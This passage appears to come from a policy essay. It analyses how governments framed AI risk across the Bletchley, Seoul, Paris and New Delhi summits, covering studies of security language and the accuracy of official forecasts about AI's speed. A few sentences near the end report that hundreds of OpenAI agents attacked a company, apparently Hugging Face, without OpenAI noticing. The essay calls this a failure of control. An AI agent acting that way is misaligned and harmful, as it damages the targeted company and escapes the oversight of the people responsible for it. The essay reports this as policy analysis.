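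The United States changed its framing most sharply. It sponsored a UN resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and voted against the UN's panel in February 2026. A change of president can explain the reversal, but the evidence of risk can't, since it had grown in between. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in a RUSI commentary that the Paris summit was partly about "adapting to post-election political realities".

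An election at home can't explain the change in Brussels, because Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission throughout. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that she repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. In the same speech, according to VOV World, she proposed a scientific panel like the one for climate, to help the world develop a fast, coordinated response. By the Paris summit she was promoting €200 billion of investment. The interests explanation fits well with *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which attributes the wider shift to commercial, technological and political pressures, including competition with China, which sharpened when DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025.

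Deference to a great power explains Britain's position less well. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a "sharp turn" in British policy after Bletchley, which brought Britain closer to Washington. But Burnham then returned to describing AI as a danger while Washington was still rejecting global rules, so deference can't be the only explanation. The AI Security Institute's warning may have influenced him, though his G20 plan came first.

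Framing also doesn't seem to explain which texts China signed. The Bletchley and Seoul texts presented the risks in much the same way, but China endorsed only Bletchley's. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China then signed in Paris. China had accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, so talk of danger is unlikely to have deterred it from signing in Seoul. A group of US allies and partners wrote the leaders' text there, which included a pledge to promote democratic values.

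Paris and New Delhi make the better comparison because both summits were about access. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text but endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. The New Delhi text left out "governance", "diversity" and the United Nations. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that its broad support was "by design", since it creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

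Governments' interests therefore explain most of the changes in framing. Wording mattered mainly where it determined who would have authority over whom. A government can accept almost any description of AI if the text gives nobody else a say over its companies. Seven cases are too few to prove this, especially since each host had watched the previous host.

### Studies of security language

Studies of securitisation also suggest that a speaker's position shapes the words they use. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the media. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

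Researchers have found two kinds of security language in government documents on AI. Threat language identifies an enemy and justifies urgent, exceptional measures. Risk language describes possible harms without a clear enemy and calls for precaution and steady management. Biden's 2023 executive order mostly uses risk language. "Regulation" makes up 20 percent of the labels researchers assigned to its text, and "militarization" makes up under 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures are 3 percent and 11 percent, and the report mentions China 696 times.

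Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute much of this contrast to each body's job. They also consider whether the president's politics explains it, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term, but they call the evidence inconclusive. One of Trump's 2020 orders is closer to risk language. The researchers chose the 25 texts themselves, and a different selection could give different proportions.

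National security language need not prevent cooperation. A state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons may make its own developers add safeguards, which also protect everyone else. If the state fears a rival instead, the same language encourages an AI race. The American record fits this pattern. Trump and Xi could agree on an incident channel because neither wants an accident, even while their dispute over chips continued.

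Guo and Zhang (2026) are more pessimistic in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They argue that the EU, the United States and China use the same words for different things, so agreement on "safety" may mean very little. They used software to find which words occur within 15 words of each other in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The software scores each pair from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the two words occur together as often as chance would predict.

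| Texts | Closest word to "safety" | Score | What Guo and Zhang conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | "Health" | 0.52 | AI is a product to certify |
| United States | "Robustness" | 0.38 | AI is a system to make reliable |
| China (*anquan*, which means both safety and security) | "Stability" | 0.24 | AI is infrastructure to keep in order |

The Chinese result supports the suspicion that China and the UK could both sign a promise of "human control" and mean different things by it. But some of the evidence rests on very few uses of a word. The software moves its 15-word window one word at a time, so a single use of a word normally appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, so the software probably found it only once. By the same calculation, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts and "health" around 65 times in the European ones,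 though "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law.

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from practice, but they go too far in concluding that technical adjustment alone cannot make coordination workable. To warn each other that an AI agent has attacked a hospital, governments need a shared definition of an incident, not a shared idea of safety. The definition is easier to agree on, though the United States and China have not yet done so.

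### What framing changed

Framing's effect on agendas is the best documented and the least surprising. Frontier risk filled the programme at Bletchley and was part of one theme out of five in Paris. But setting an agenda is almost the same as framing the issue, so this difference mostly shows that hosts control their own meetings.

For signatures, the evidence is only that they varied with the wording. No government has published an account of which phrase decided its vote.

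The effect on institutions is much clearer, because documents record it. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders acknowledged the testing plan from Bletchley and agreed to build on it together. The network of institutes and Bengio's series of reports both grew out of the early summits and outlasted the framing that produced them. Britain and the United States renamed their institutes but kept them testing models.

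*Position* (2026), a paper about whether tests can support safety claims, treats those new names and the summits' move from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" as a retreat from checking for catastrophic risks before release. It acknowledges that each change had its own cause. The summits' texts do show this retreat, but it is harder to see in Britain, where the institute's remit still includes loss of control.

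The effect of framing on developers' conduct is the hardest to trace. The Seoul deadline seems to have pushed several companies into publishing safety frameworks, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. These three companies partly wrote the model that governments then asked others to follow. *Position* finds that Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models' inner workings, towards more practical methods, and that this shift "tracks" the change in governments' language. But Anthropic went the other way, and there is no evidence that officials' language influenced either company.

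### Were officials right about speed?

Most official claims about speed can't be checked or proved false, because they give no date or measure. In July 2023 Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told the Security Council that "we urgently need to shape the global governance of transformative technologies", according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that it was meeting at "a decisive moment", according to a United Nations transcript. Burnham's tipping point is the latest example.

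In May 2025, von der Leyen told the Annual EU Budget Conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen, 2025). She was arguing for a more flexible budget, because the EU commits 90 percent of its spending in advance.

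In November 2025 more than 70 scientists signed a letter asking the European Commission president to withdraw her statement on AI, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. A week later the letter had over 200 signatories, according to Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) reproduces part of it. The Commission had disclosed, after what the signatories called a lengthy process, that the claim relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The signatories called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

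The scientists were right to criticize von der Leyen's evidence, because a forecast from three people who sell AI or its chips is not a scientific assessment, and Bengio's first full report had been available since January. But her date was right. By September 2026 a model had solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and in December two companies announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography. Her word "approach" is vague, and AI still does worse on open-ended work than on tasks with checkable answers. Even so, her forecast was a better basis for planning than 2050.

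The Commission had already backed away from von der Leyen's claim. A spokesperson told RTÉ that it was "not predicting human-level AI next year" and was saying only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This narrower claim, which von der Leyen could have made in May, was a sensible basis for a flexible budget.

British papers from 2023 have a mixed record. One government paper on the risks of generative AI to 2025 forecast that the technology was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. That was about right, since the most common harms of those two years were familiar ones such as fraud and faked images. The discussion paper for the Bletchley summit described agents that got stuck in loops and models that gave hackers limited help, and both descriptions were soon out of date.

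Some warnings came true sooner than officials seem to have expected. In October 2023 Sunak treated loss of control as an extreme and unlikely case, and in May 2024 ministers in Seoul listed evading human oversight as something laboratories should test for. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without OpenAI noticing. This was a failure of control outside a laboratory, though far less severe than the disaster Sunak had in mind.

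Other warnings have not come true. Nobody has permanently lost control of AI, and the fear of AI-assisted biological weapons still rests on test results rather than known attacks. This is weak reassurance about rare disasters, because even if the risk were 5 percent a year, the chance of three years without one would be 0.95³, or about 86 percent.

Governments have not kept up with the pace they describe. In 2024 Belfield expected summits every six to twelve months, but the gap between them has grown each time, from just over six months to nearly nine, then twelve, and it will be sixteen when leaders meet in Geneva in June 2027.

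### The costs of urgent language, and of avoiding it

The most obvious harm from urgent language is lost credibility. Von der Leyen lost some by citing no evidence for a claim that largely held up. A leader whose warning gives a date and proves wrong would lose more, and would make the next warning easier to ignore, even if it were better and came from someone else.

Urgency also encourages secrecy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells include secrecy among the exceptional measures that threat language justifies. Britain's institute shares test results with allies but not with the public, and the National Security Agency reportedly asked two companies to pause their cryptography research. There may be good reasons for both, but outsiders can't judge them. Securing humanity also gives power to whoever does it. Hobson (2023) criticizes writers on existential security, who tend to assume that "securing"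 humanity is plainly good, or implicitly prefer order to the messier possibilities of global politics.

Examples of rushed rules are harder to find, mainly because governments have made so few rules. The best example is Biden's executive order, which he could issue quickly because it needed no vote in Congress. For the same reason, Trump could revoke it on his first day in office, less than fifteen months later. Haste can also push a government towards the wrong project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would add to the danger that many of the other warnings describe.

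Avoiding urgent language has drawbacks too, though they attract less attention. It helps get signatures, as New Delhi showed, but critics told reporters that the New Delhi text was too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn. The text gives finance ministers no reason to pay for testing and doesn't require companies to disclose anything. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after the New Delhi summit, none of the summit texts gave any government a right to be told about it.
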